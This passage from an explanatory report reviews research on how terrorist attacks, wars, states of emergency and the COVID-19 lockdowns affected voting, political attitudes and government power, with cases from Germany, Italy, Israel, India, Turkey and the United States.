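Unlike the studies so far, *Terrorism and Voting* (Sabet, Liebald and Friebel, 2023) measures support for a far-right party on its own. It examines 232 attacks in Germany between 2010 and 2020 and the vote for the AfD.

Terrorists tend to choose larger towns, so comparing places that suffered an attack with all others would be misleading. Sabet and his colleagues instead compared municipalities where an attack succeeded with municipalities where one failed. They counted an attack as a success if it had its immediate physical effect, whether or not it served the attackers' wider aims. In one successful attack, in April 2015, a man threw firecrackers at an asylum seeker's home in Saxony and stabbed him. In a failed attack a month earlier, an incendiary device thrown near a parliamentary building in Berlin did not ignite. Whether a device works is largely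 a matter of luck, and the two groups of municipalities had been similar in their refugee numbers, their earlier AfD vote and their Nazi vote in 1933.

After a successful attack, the AfD's vote share in state elections rose by 4.5 percentage points more than after a failed one, a difference equal to about a quarter of its average share. Surprisingly, right-wing extremists carried out more than half of all the attacks, and three-quarters of the first attacks on each municipality, which the comparison relies on. Three-quarters of these first attacks targeted foreigners, so violence against immigrants seems to have increased the vote for the AfD, the party most hostile to immigration.

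Surveys that followed the same people over several years suggest how this might happen. After a successful attack, residents placed themselves further to the right and worried more about immigration, but not more about terrorism. In an earlier version of the study, Sabet and colleagues also found that local newspapers covered successful attacks more heavily and used more words related to Islam and terrorism in that coverage. The AfD's gain was nearly twice as large after the attacks that received the most coverage. So an attack on a refugee home may have made people think more about refugees than about the attacker.

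The size of the effect, which the earlier version put at 6 points, is uncertain. Only about 32 of the attacks (14%) failed, so there cannot be many municipalities where every attack failed. The study also finds that successful attacks raised turnout in state elections by about 14 points. That is hard to believe when the attacks injured one person on average, and it may mean that the two groups of municipalities differed in some way that the checks missed. The main conclusion survived peer review, and *Terrorism and Voting* (Liebald, Sabet and Friebel, 2025), the journal version, still reports a significant increase in the AfD vote.

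### Elections across Europe

Local effects like these do not necessarily shift the national vote. In April 2017, a police officer was murdered on the Champs-Élysées three days before the first round of the French presidential election. Marine Le Pen of the National Front won 21%, slightly less than in most polls before the attack, although many people had expected the attack to help her.

Peri and colleagues studied how terrorist attacks affected 393 elections in 39 European countries between 1970 and 2017. Attacks as a whole had little effect on the results, but those by groups that had crossed a border increased the vote for nationalist parties. The researchers found weaker evidence that these cross-border attacks also helped left-leaning parties and parties at either extreme.

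International attacks are too rare to explain much of the nationalist vote. They made up 8% of the attacks since 1970, and 21 of the 541 attacks in 2017. Peri and colleagues conclude that these attacks cannot account for the rise of nationalist parties since the mid-2000s.

The distinction between domestic and international attacks is also imprecise. The database never classes an attack by a lone individual as international, and the researchers counted attacks by unidentified groups, 39% of the total, as domestic. The domestic category therefore includes some attacks that voters associated with foreigners, which could hide the effect of those attacks. The German result does not necessarily conflict with this one, because a few points in 124 municipalities would hardly change a national total.

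The same researchers analysed interviews with more than 346,000 people in 30 European countries. They found little sign that attacks changed attitudes to immigrants or trust in government. Attacks may instead have made voters give more weight to opinions they already held, as the refugee crisis may have done.

### How far attitudes move

*How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, a meta-analysis by Godefroidt, is the widest survey of the evidence on attitudes. It converts 1,733 estimates from 326 studies, with more than 400,000 participants, to a common scale and averages them.

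She expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, terrorism had small correlations with hostility to other groups (0.126), conservative attitudes (0.131) and rally effects (0.090). By her calculation, terrorism would move someone who felt neutral about the Republican Party, at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, to about 57.

Even these averages may overstate the effect of an attack. Many of the studies asked people how much they feared terrorism and compared that fear with their politics, but conservatives may already worry more about terrorism. In studies of people's exposure to specific acts of violence, the correlation with conservatism was only 0.072, and the correlation with hostility to other groups was not statistically significant.

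The attackers' ideology appears to matter. The correlation with conservative attitudes was 0.130 for Islamist terrorism and 0.076 for other kinds. For hostility to other groups, the correlations were 0.121 and 0.056, though the second could be due to chance. But only 2% of the estimates concerned extreme-right terrorism, too few to conclude that the public reacts less to it, and the German study suggests otherwise.

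Publication bias can also distort an average, because journals may reject studies that find no effect. Godefroidt saw little evidence of it except in the research on rallies, where the true average is probably lower than the published one.

The research on rallies also depends heavily on a single event. Studies of the attacks of 11 September 2001 had an average correlation of 0.224, compared with 0.061 for all other studies, and support for Bush increased the most. In Israel the average was practically zero. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, found that much of the evidence for a rally in Europe also came from exceptional cases, such as the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting in Paris in 2015.

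American opinion also did not turn uniformly against Muslims after 11 September. The Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans had a favourable view of Muslim Americans in November 2001, up from 45% in March. Bush had visited a mosque six days after the attacks and described Islam as peaceful, which may have influenced his supporters especially. Fear was still widespread, and many Americans were willing to give up some civil liberties for security, which made new counter-terrorism laws easier to pass. The Republicans gained seats in both houses of Congress in the 2002 midterm elections, which is unusual for a president's party.

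In *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2026) extended Godefroidt's data to test some researchers' view that people in Western countries have since grown used to Islamist attacks and no longer react much to them. Newer studies reported smaller effects, but the decline disappeared once the three researchers accounted for differences between the studies. The older research was mostly American, much of it dealt with 11 September, and American studies report larger effects in any period. The number of earlier attacks in a country made little difference to the size of the effect.

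They also compared the two attacks near London Bridge in June 2017 and November 2019. Both took place during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that matched their opinions with the parties' positions. In both years, people who used it in the days after the attack favoured tougher security and immigration policies than people who had used it just before. The shifts were of similar size, but Theresa May's Conservative government lost its majority five days after the first attack, while Boris Johnson's won a large one thirteen days after the second.

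## Wars and the elections that follow them

Wars kill far more people than most terrorist attacks and can last for years. A government also usually has some choice whether to enter a war or keep fighting it, so voters may blame their own leaders as well as the enemy for the deaths. They may also judge those leaders differently during the fighting and after it. Elections are rare during large wars because governments tend to postpone them. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, and Italy held none between 1913 and 1919.

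### Casualties and wartime leaders

De Juan, Haass and colleagues (2023) write in *War and Nationalism* that research on the Vietnam and Iraq wars suggests people in places with more casualties become less supportive of the government and the war, at least in the short term. For example, David Karol and Edward Miguel found that in the 2004 American presidential election, George W. Bush did worse, relative to his 2000 result, in states with more soldiers killed or wounded in Iraq. They estimated that without the roughly 10,000 American casualties, he would have won nearly 2 percentage points more of the national vote, in an election he won by less than 3 points. As with Alder and Birch, this comparison misses any effect the war had on voters in every state, so the war as a whole may have reduced his vote by less than this, or even increased it.

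Winston Churchill lost the British election of July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, although most people approved of his leadership in the war. Labour won 393 of the 640 seats. Voters cared most about housing and jobs, and many blamed the Conservatives for the unemployment of the 1930s. Labour's leaders had served in Churchill's coalition since 1940, so voting Labour did not mean opposing the war against Hitler. The result is good evidence that a leader's wartime popularity may not outlast the war, but weak evidence about whether war makes people prefer hardliners.

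### War deaths, socialists and fascists in Italy

Italy joined the First World War in 1915, although most members of parliament opposed doing so. It lost more than half a million soldiers and, though on the winning side, gained less territory than it had hoped for. Nationalists complained of a "mutilated victory". But in the first election after the war, in November 1919, voters rewarded the parties that had opposed it. The Socialists doubled their share to 32% and became the largest party. The fascists, whom Benito Mussolini had organised that March, won no seats.

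In Italy's 1924 election, fascist lists won more than 65% of the vote. Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues (2022) argue in *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* that the First World War strengthened the Socialists, and that fear of the Socialists then strengthened the fascists.

The study compared election results from 5,775 municipalities with a military roll of honour listing 529,000 dead. It counted only foot soldiers, because volunteers and elite assault troops may have come from places keener on the war. The Socialists did better in 1919 where more of these foot soldiers had died relative to the male population. Without any such deaths, the Socialist vote would have been about 6.5 percentage points lower.

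Comparing Socialist towns with others would hide any fascist backlash, because the left-wing traditions that made a town vote Socialist also made it unwelcoming to fascists. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore used a method called instrumental variables to isolate the part of the Socialist vote that war deaths could explain. In its simplest form, the method divides the effect of the deaths on later fascist support by their effect on the Socialist vote. Suppose heavy losses added 4 points to a town's Socialist vote in 1919 and 2 points to its fascist vote in 1924. Each extra Socialist point would then have added half a point to the fascist vote, which is about what they found for 1924.

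The table applies their estimates to the Socialists' total rise of 15.6 points between 1913 and 1919.

| Measure of fascist strength | Average | Part linked to the Socialist rise |
|---|---|---|
| Violent incidents per 1,000 people, 1920–22 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Towns with a party branch, 1921 | 14.5% | 7.9 points |
| Vote share, 1921 | 5.1% | 1.3 points |
| Vote share, 1924 | 61.9% | 8 points |

Fear of the Socialists accounts for most of the violence but a much smaller share of the vote. The study's introduction attributes about a quarter of the fascists' gain between 1919 and 1924 to this fear. That matches the estimate for 1921, but the estimate for 1924 is closer to an eighth.

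The method works only if war deaths were unrelated to a town's earlier politics and affected fascism only by strengthening the Socialists. Good evidence supports the first condition. Once the researchers had controlled for province and regiment, a town's death rate had no clear relationship with 16 earlier characteristics, including its Socialist vote in 1913, literacy, crime and strikes. The second condition cannot be proved, but one test supports it. In towns where the Socialists were weak, such as those where they had fielded no candidate in 1913, heavier losses did not lead to more fascist activity. If grief or wounded pride had driven people directly to the fascists, heavier losses should have increased fascist activity in those towns too. Heavier losses also did not raise the Nationalist Party's vote in 1919.

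The estimates are less secure, because the one for the 1921 vote falls just short of statistical significance and the 1924 election took place with Mussolini in office and his squads intimidating voters. It is also unclear what frightened the fascists' supporters. The extra Socialist votes made the party more likely to win the town council in 1920 but had no measurable effect on the number of farm strikes.

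Scholars disagree about who these supporters were. William Brustein argued that people who voted fascist in 1921 were probably not reacting to a "Red Menace". He and others have suggested that many were disappointed Socialists. Acemoglu and colleagues find instead that most of the effect came from right-wing and centre-right voters uniting behind the fascists. The shift was also larger where landowners were well organised and local elites were more numerous.

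Landowners had reason to worry after the local elections of 1920, in which the Socialists went from controlling 300 municipalities to 2,100. The party had also committed itself to taking power by force. Landowners' associations paid for fascist squads, which attacked unions and town councils. In Bologna in November 1920, the fascists provoked fighting that left ten socialists dead, and the government responded by dissolving the elected council. Squads elsewhere then copied the tactic.

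Italy's elites, rather than its voters, put Mussolini in office. Fascists won only about 5% of the vote in 1921, largely because the liberal prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, had included them in his electoral alliance. When some 25,000 of Mussolini's followers marched on Rome in October 1922, the king refused to let the army stop them and asked Mussolini to form a government. This supports Bermeo's view that elites do more than voters to end democracies, and Giolitti's alliance with the Fascists is the kind of centre-right choice that Ziblatt warns about.

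### Bereaved towns in Germany and heroes in France

German war deaths seem to have helped nationalists more directly. De Juan and his co-authors collected records of 7.5 million German soldiers who were wounded or killed in the First World War, and calculated what share of each county's casualties had died. They used this share because whether a soldier hit by a shell survived was largely a matter of luck, while deaths per inhabitant would also depend on how many local men had gone to fight.

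Between the wars, the combined vote for the Nazis and the older German National People's Party was 2.6 points higher in counties where this share was above the median. That gap is too small to explain why the Nazi vote rose so sharply after 1928, but it suggests that war losses had already made some places more nationalist before the slump.

De Juan and colleagues attribute the gap to grief among civilians more than among veterans. Psychologists have found that confronting death can make people more attached to their own group and more hostile to others. Soldiers at the front saw both sides suffer, while people at home saw only their own side's dead. Membership records and the life stories of 560 Nazis also suggested that the effect came from civilians. The effect was stronger where communities had built monuments to earlier wars, probably because shared mourning reached people who had not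 lost anyone themselves.

In *Loose Cannons*, Koenig finds that places in Germany with more veterans moved from the left to the right, and thinks that serving in the war had made the men receptive to nationalism and anti-communism. De Juan and his co-authors summarise his results as showing that the conservative parties benefited, but not the Nazis. In Italy, places with more of the older veterans voted more for the Socialists in 1919, perhaps because the party had campaigned to bring soldiers home early.

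So the same war pushed bereaved Italians towards an anti-war party and bereaved Germans towards nationalists. One reason may be that the Italian Socialists had opposed the war from the start, while Germany's Social Democrats, its main left-wing party, had voted to fund it. Germany had also lost, which made it easier for nationalists to promise revenge.

The French case depends on the prestige of one general, Philippe Pétain. The army rotated its regiments through the battle of Verdun in 1916, and 53% of its line regiments happened to serve there under him. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2021) compared the home towns of these regiments with those of other regiments. The towns had been similar before the war, but afterwards the ones linked to Pétain increasingly voted for the right. When he led the Vichy regime, which collaborated with Nazi Germany from 1940 to 1944,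 these towns produced 7% more collaborators per head than the others.

Cagé and colleagues argue that the men who fought at Verdun had become heroes and so could make Pétain's authoritarian ideas respectable to their neighbours. Combat alone cannot explain the difference between the towns, since many of the other regiments had fought hard too. A later version of *Heroes and Villains* reports that the towns diverged most after Pétain began openly expressing authoritarian views, many years after the battle. This delay fits with *The war has ruined us for everything*, which argues that a war can influence elections for a very long time if monuments and ceremonies keep its memory alive and politicians exploit it.

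### Israel since October 2023

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the country already had a hardline government. Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud governed with two ultra-Orthodox parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism, and with the far right, mainly Itamar Ben-Gvir's Otzma Yehudit and Bezalel Smotrich's Religious Zionism. The coalition held 64 of the 120 seats in parliament. Both the rally effect and earlier Israeli studies of terrorism gave reason to expect it to gain support.

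Israel's governing coalition lost heavily in polls after the Hamas attack of October 2023. A poll for the newspaper *Maariv* within a week of the attack gave it about 42 seats. Likud fell from 32 to 19, while the centrist party of Benny Gantz, a former military chief, rose from 12 to 41. Many Israelis blamed the government for failing to prevent the attack, but they turned to a rival with a military record rather than to the peace movement. In polls during 2024, Itamar Ben-Gvir's far-right party often stood above the six seats it had held, while Bezalel Smotrich's struggled to reach the 3.25% of the vote needed to enter parliament.

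Israel held its next election on 27 October 2026. The table compares the final seat counts, from JNS's *Right-wing bloc wins Israeli election with 53 seats, Likud takes top spot*, with those of 2022.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likud | 32 | 27 |
| Far-right parties | 14 | 13 |
| Ultra-Orthodox parties | 18 | 13 |
| *Netanyahu's bloc* | *64* | *53* |
| *Rival Jewish-led parties* | *46* | *48* |
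| *Arab-led parties* | *10* | *19* |

Netanyahu's bloc regained much of the support it had lost in the polls but finished eight seats short of a majority. The far right lost only one seat, so its share of the bloc rose from 22% to 25%.

Few seats moved between the two main Jewish-led blocs. Netanyahu's bloc lost 11, but the rival bloc, led by Gadi Eisenkot, another former military chief, gained only two. The other nine went to parties that mainly represent Arab citizens of Israel. Khaleej Times' *Israel's Eisenkot courts ultra-Orthodox parties, again rejects Netanyahu's hand* (2026) attributes these parties' record result to anger at the government. Likud said that vote-buying had helped the Arab-led parties and called the election "stolen", but the allegations were unproven, according to Business Today's *Israel election*.

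The change in seats also exaggerates how many people changed their minds. In 2022 an Arab party and a left-wing party each narrowly missed the threshold for entering parliament, so their combined vote, about 6% of the total, won no seats. Netanyahu's opponents won about as many votes as his bloc that year. Much of his loss in 2026 may therefore reflect better organisation among his opponents. Israel also had long disputes over the courts and military service for ultra-Orthodox men, which makes the war's effect on the result hard to isolate.

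Party positions, however, show signs of hardening on both sides. In July 2024 parliament voted 68 to 9 to reject a Palestinian state, with support from both the coalition and Gantz's party. Israelis may thus have reversed the pattern Gould and Klor found for earlier decades, when attacks moved votes to the right but made people more willing to give up territory.

The opposition's attitude to Arab parties has changed too, though less than its campaign promises suggested. Naftali Bennett, a right-wing former prime minister whose list belongs to Eisenkot's bloc, led a government in 2021 that included the Arab party Ra'am. Before the 2026 vote, he pledged not to govern with Arab parties, according to The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026). Avigdor Liberman, who had served in the same government, made a similar promise.

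These pledges matter because Eisenkot needs support from outside his bloc to form a majority. Azulay (2026) reports in *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government* that 67 lawmakers recommended him as prime minister after the election. His bloc and the Arab-led parties together hold the same number of seats. Netanyahu argued that the country was in "existential danger" and needed a unity government. He offered to let Eisenkot serve first as prime minister, according to JNS's *Netanyahu offers Eisenkot first turn as prime minister in unity government* (2026), but the talks broke down.

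On 2 December Bennett said he would not join a government that relied on the Joint List, the larger of the two Arab-led groups. He objected, among other things, to its description of the war in Gaza as genocide (*Eisenkot's path to ousting Netanyahu narrows as coalition ally sets new demand*, 2026). But *Build your own coalition* (Rosenberg, 2026) points out that he did not rule out Ra'am, which puts him close to his 2021 position. The next day, the other six lawmakers from his party announced that they would negotiate with Eisenkot on their own. With three days left before Eisenkot's first deadline to form a government, Netanyahu was still caretaker prime minister.

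## Emergency powers and whether governments give them back

Israel declared a state of emergency in May 1948, five days after independence, and its parliament has kept renewing it under both left-wing and right-wing governments. This didn't require an extremist party to win votes. A crisis can give more power to whoever governs, and some of that power may outlast the crisis.

### How a state of emergency works

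About nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014. The head of state can declare an emergency in 81% of the constitutions with such rules, up from 59% in 1950. Just over half require someone else to approve the declaration, usually one or both chambers of parliament.

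About 69% of constitutions let the government suspend some rights, such as freedom of movement and assembly, during an emergency. Police can often search homes without a warrant, and the government may be able to censor the press or use soldiers inside the country. Only 15% of emergency provisions expressly forbid the government to dissolve parliament while the emergency lasts.

Rules for ending an emergency are often weak. Only 36% of constitutions both set a time limit and require the legislature to approve any extension. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority for each successive extension, so that an ever smaller minority could end the emergency.

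South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. When President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to the parliament building, 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end it. He complied within hours. But the rule would not have been enough on its own. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* also credits the crowds, the parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the security forces.

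In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that no democracy can survive a grave crisis without emergency powers. After studying how Weimar Germany misused its emergency article, he set out eleven conditions for using such powers safely. A government should take them only if the constitutional order depends on it. Those who will hold the powers should not make that decision, and they should know from the start how the powers will end. During the emergency, they should obey the law, restrict rights no more than necessary, make no permanent changes, include everyone who supports the constitution and answer for everything they do. Someone else should decide when the emergency is over, the powers should not outlast the crisis, and the country should then return as fully as possible to its earlier condition.

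Most current constitutions fail to meet at least one of these conditions, because a head of state who can declare an emergency often also exercises the emergency powers. Rossiter himself doubted that the last condition could be fully met. He wrote that every constitutional government that had used such powers had come out of the crisis with a permanently stronger state.

### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs made this observation central to his theory of why American government grew in the twentieth century. He divided each crisis into five stages. The table traces the president's power to control financial dealings with foreigners through these stages.

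| Stage | What happens to government | The president's power |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | It grows slowly | No general control over foreign exchange |
| Expansion | It quickly takes on new powers | Congress passes the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 |
| Maturity | It uses them | Woodrow Wilson's government restricts currency dealings and gold exports |
| Retrenchment | It gives up some of them | Most controls end in 1919, but the act stays in force |
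| After the crisis | It grows again from a higher level | Franklin Roosevelt uses the act to close the banks in 1933 |

Roosevelt's decision was legally doubtful because the act covered only wartime. Three days later, Congress extended it to any national emergency that a president declared. Harry Truman declared one over the Korean War in 1950. Lyndon Johnson relied on Truman's declaration in 1968, fifteen years after the fighting stopped, to limit American companies' investment abroad. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, and the oldest was Roosevelt's.

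Higgs's test for a ratchet is whether government is bigger after a crisis than it would have become at its earlier rate of growth. Comparing its size before and after the crisis is not enough, since it might have grown anyway. Suppose an index of government size stands at 100 and rises by 2% a year. Without a crisis, it would reach about 110 after five years. If a war pushes it to 150 and it falls back to 120 by then, the ratchet has added about 10 points, but if it falls to 108, there is no ratchet.

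Higgs cared more about the scope of government than its size. Conscription, for example, gives a government a new kind of authority, whereas hiring more volunteer soldiers only raises its spending. He thought governments prefer conscription and price controls in a crisis partly because these hide costs that voters would notice at once if they were paid through taxes. New agencies and legal precedents survive the crisis, and people who lived through it come to see the wider powers as normal. This change in attitudes is the hardest part of his argument to test, because many other things also changed Americans' views of government during the century.

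### Powers that governments gave up

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the ratchet theory has little support. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they defend the tendency of American judges to defer to the government in wartime. They question whether any mechanism would stop legislators from taking powers back once the danger has passed, and whether a lasting change is necessarily bad. In *Emergencies and political change*, they add that a crisis can free a country from a stagnant political order. Deposit insurance, which began in the banking crisis of 1933, is a permanent extension of government that few Americans would want to reverse.

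Governments have in fact given up many emergency powers:

- The United States returned the railways to their owners in 1920, after running them during the First World War. In the same year Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made it a crime to abuse the government in print.
- Most American price controls and rationing ended within two years of the Second World War.
- Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952.

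These examples show that a lasting gain in power is not inevitable, but they don't refute Higgs, who expected governments to give back part of what they took. Higgs also focused mainly on economic powers, many of which have lasted, while Posner and Vermeule focus mainly on civil liberties. Americans had much broader free speech rights in 2000 than in 1900, despite two world wars and the Cold War, which is hard to explain if each crisis permanently removes some liberty.

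Posner and Vermeule do not deny that power moves to the executive while a crisis lasts. Vermeule (2008) accepts that it usually does, and asks whether executives receive more power than a rational legislature would give them.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

A government can also use temporary powers to weaken its opponents, so that nobody can make it give the powers back. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An increase of that size would raise a 4% risk of decline to 7%.

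The estimate does not show that emergencies cause the decline. Leaders who want more power have a reason to declare emergencies, and might have undermined democracy without them. The crisis that prompted the declaration could also cause the decline. Lührmann and Rooney allowed for factors such as economic development and inequality, according to their Good Authority article *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), but no database records how ambitious a leader is. The size of the association is also uncertain. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put it at 59% and more cautiously called emergencies a potential symptom of a democracy in trouble.

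Natural disasters allow a better test because leaders cannot cause them. In a comparison of up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, after adjusting for the number of people affected. Abuses such as torture and political imprisonment also increased more after large disasters in countries with greater emergency powers. But the results were similar whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so the declaration may matter less than the constitution or the kind of country that adopts it.

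Constitutional design seems to influence when governments declare emergencies. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that easier procedures for declaring an emergency led to more declarations after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. Governments facing turmoil were more likely to declare an emergency if the country was also in an economic crisis. Countries with no emergency rules in their constitutions declared emergencies more often than countries with them.

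Governments also declare emergencies unlawfully. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and found that 115, about one in seven, were unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, although the two have similar emergency powers on paper. Bjørnskov and Voigt rate these powers from 0 (tightly limited) to 1 (unlimited), and both kinds of regime average 0.31. Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because some governments that could not get approval went ahead without it.

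Strong emergency powers may encourage wars. *Emergency Powers in Democracies and International Conflict* finds that democracies whose leaders would gain more power in an emergency are more likely to become involved in international conflicts. The extra legal powers might outlast a wartime rise in the polls, which may fade too quickly to make a war worthwhile for a leader.

### India and Turkey

In June 1975 an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, which threatened both her seat in parliament and her office. Thirteen days later, the president declared a state of emergency at her request, citing "internal disturbance". An earlier emergency, from the 1971 war with Pakistan, was still in force. The government censored newspapers and detained more than 100,000 people. It also ran a mass sterilisation campaign, often using coercion. The Supreme Court ruled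 in 1976 that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment, and parliament postponed the election due that year.

Gandhi then called an election for March 1977, released most opposition leaders and relaxed censorship. Historians still debate why, though she probably expected to win. Her Congress party fell from 352 seats to 154. It won none of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh, where the sterilisation campaign had been especially harsh, and Gandhi lost her own seat. The new parliament changed the constitution in 1978 so that only war, external aggression or armed rebellion could justify a national emergency. Both chambers now had to approve any emergency by a two-thirds majority within a month and renew it every six months. India therefore ended up with tighter limits on emergency powers than it had before the crisis.

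Part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016. About 250 people died resisting the coup, and every party in parliament condemned it. The government declared a state of emergency five days later and kept it in force for two years. It dismissed more than 140,000 people from their jobs, jailed more than 40,000 accused of plotting and closed about 1,500 civil groups, according to Lührmann and Rooney. Many of those affected had no proven connection with the coup.

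Erdoğan used the emergency to change the rules before voters could remove him. In an April 2017 referendum, 51% of voters approved constitutional changes that abolished the post of prime minister and let the president issue decrees in normal times. He won the presidential election of June 2018 while Selahattin Demirtaş, the main Kurdish candidate, campaigned from prison. When the emergency ended the next month, parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

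Courts gave little protection in either country. Turkey's Constitutional Court decided in 2016 that it could not review emergency decrees. The main difference was that Gandhi let her opponents campaign fairly freely, so angry voters could remove her. The coup attempt had also given many Turks a real reason to fear disorder, and Erdoğan already controlled much of the media. Both countries appear in the Israel Democracy Institute's comparison, which finds that emergencies can speed up democratic decline. But it covers only five democracies, all of which had declined substantially, so it cannot show how often an emergency ends harmlessly.

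### Counter-terrorism powers after 2001

Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which made it easier for the government to search property and collect records. Congress had set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Intelligence agencies secretly used one of the other two to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress banned this bulk collection in 2015, two years after the contractor Edward Snowden revealed it, and let the provision lapse in 2020.

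Britain also kept some powers and gave up others. In 2001 parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The country's highest court ruled in 2004 that this breached their human rights, and parliament replaced detention with "control orders", which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. In 2011 it also cut the time police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge, from 28 days to 14.

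France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks lasted almost two years. Just before it ended in 2017, parliament made milder versions of several of its powers permanent, though police now needed a judge's approval to search a home. Counting only formal emergencies would miss these changes. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by building up the state's repressive machinery and encouraging populist politics, and less through emergency powers.

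*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries and found that more terrorist incidents made governments more likely to declare an emergency, and that government repression generally increased afterwards. Governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected them to be unpopular. This suggests that people who rally behind their leaders after an attack may not welcome restrictions on their own freedom.

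### Emergency powers in the United States since 2025

After the Senate committee's findings, Congress limited the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime. But in 1977 it passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president use many of the same powers in an emergency arising from a foreign threat. In 2025 Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and became the first president to use the act to impose tariffs. Government lawyers cited Richard Nixon's temporary tariffs of 1971 as a precedent, according to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*.

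In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Three conservative justices, two of them Trump appointees, joined the three liberals. The Court interpreted the wording of the act and did not decide whether the drug trade or the trade deficit was a real emergency. By then the government had collected roughly $175 billion from the tariffs. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new 10% tariff under another law, which limits it to 150 days (Associated Press, 2026, *What happens next after the Supreme Court slapped down Trump's tariffs*).

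Trump also lost a case over sending the National Guard, the states' part-time military force, into Illinois against the governor's wishes. He argued that protests against immigration officers amounted to a rebellion or the danger of one, but two lower courts disagreed. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let the deployment go ahead, in a preliminary decision that set no precedent, according to WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025).

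These defeats were exceptions. The Spokesman-Review's *With tariffs ruling, Supreme Court reasserts its power to check executive* reports that the Court ruled in Trump's favour in 24 of 28 urgent cases in his second term. Many of these rulings concerned dismissals and immigration, not emergency powers, but they make it harder to present the Court as a consistent check on the president.

Congress has less control over emergencies than it intended. A 1976 law let it end one by a vote of both chambers, without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end an emergency over a president's veto. In 2019 it voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency lasted until Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office. In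 *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Ilya Somin, a law professor who had helped to bring one of the tariff cases, called on Congress to start limiting these powers.

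## The COVID-19 pandemic

By the end of March 2020 most governments had closed schools, borders or businesses because of the coronavirus. Voters in nearly every country faced the same threat at about the same time, whoever governed them, which makes the pandemic a good test of the four views of crises. But no untouched country was left to serve as Birch, so most studies compare days, districts or parties within countries that the virus had already reached.

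In early 2020, those who thought that crises push voters to the extremes had good reason to expect far-right gains. Economic output in the European Union fell by about 6% that year. The disease came from abroad, which suited parties that wanted to close borders. Scientists and ministers disagreed in public, which is close to what Stenner means by a normative threat. The rally view implied that governments would gain support and lose it within months, although the virus fitted Mueller's definition poorly because it spread over weeks and no enemy caused it. The elite view implied that the outcome would depend on how leaders responded, including whether they used emergency powers against their opponents. If slower change matters more, the far-right vote should have returned to its earlier path after a short interruption.

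### The first months

The Tony Blair Institute (2020), a think tank, averaged polls from eight west European countries and found that the main governing parties gained more than 5 percentage points in the first months of the pandemic, while radical-right parties lost almost 5. Support for junior coalition partners and mainstream opposition parties barely changed, so the shift was not a general return to the political centre.

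Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, investigated what caused the rise. They happened to have a survey under way in western Europe between 2 March and 3 April 2020, when seven of the countries locked down. In each, they compared people who answered just before the lockdown with people who answered just after. The two groups were similar in age, education and interest in politics. After the lockdown, support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 percentage points higher, and trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher by about 3% of the scale. People did not place themselves further to the left or the right.

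Bol and his co-authors think voters were rewarding governments for a necessary policy. They argue that if fear of the virus had caused the rise in support, support should also have grown with the number of deaths, and it did not. Closing schools or workplaces had no measurable effect either.

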